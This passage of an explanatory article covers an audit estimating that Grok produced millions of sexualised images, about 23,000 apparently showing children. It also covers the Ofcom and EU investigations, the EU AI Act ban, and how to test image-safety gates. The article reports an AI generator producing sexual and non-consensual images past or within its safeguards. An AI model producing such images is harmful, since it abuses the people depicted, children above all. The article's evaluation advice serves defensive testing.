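The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined a random sample of 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million pictures Grok produced over 11 days. It estimated that about three million were sexualised and that about 23,000 of those appeared to show children. The estimate of 23,000 implies only about 100 such pictures in the sample, so chance alone could make it about a fifth too high or too low.

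This kind of audit can find misses without relying on the operator's flags. However, the group used its own definition of "sexualised", which included adults in revealing clothes. To calculate the gate's miss rate, a tester would have to apply xAI's policy to the same pictures, and to determine how many were illegal, they would have to apply each country's law. If the policy allowed a harmful picture, the classifier made no error by releasing it, and better recall would not have blocked it.

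X first let only paying users generate images in public replies, then said it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. Ofcom had already opened a formal investigation into X on 12 January, and the European Commission opened one on 26 January. Both concerned X's duties to assess and reduce risks, which cover more than the accuracy of any one classifier.

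### What the new EU ban asks of providers

From 2 December 2026, the EU's AI Act will prohibit AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers both tools made for this purpose and general systems that lack reasonable safeguards against producing such images. The provider of a general image generator therefore needs evidence that its safeguards are reasonable, but the law does not set a maximum miss rate.

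A low flag rate would be poor evidence that a gate works, since a gate that catches nothing also has a low flag rate. More useful evidence would include recall on suitable test images, results of tests against attackers who could adapt, and a record of how quickly the provider fixed reported failures. For child abuse material, direct measurement is difficult because the law limits possession of test images.

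A gate can't determine from a picture whether the person in it consented, but it can check whether the user uploaded a photograph of a real person and asked for an intimate version. A provider could then block all such edits, including those with consent, or require proof of consent before allowing them. In either case, testers should use pairs of requests that differ only in whether the person is real or fictional, and count the gate's errors on both.
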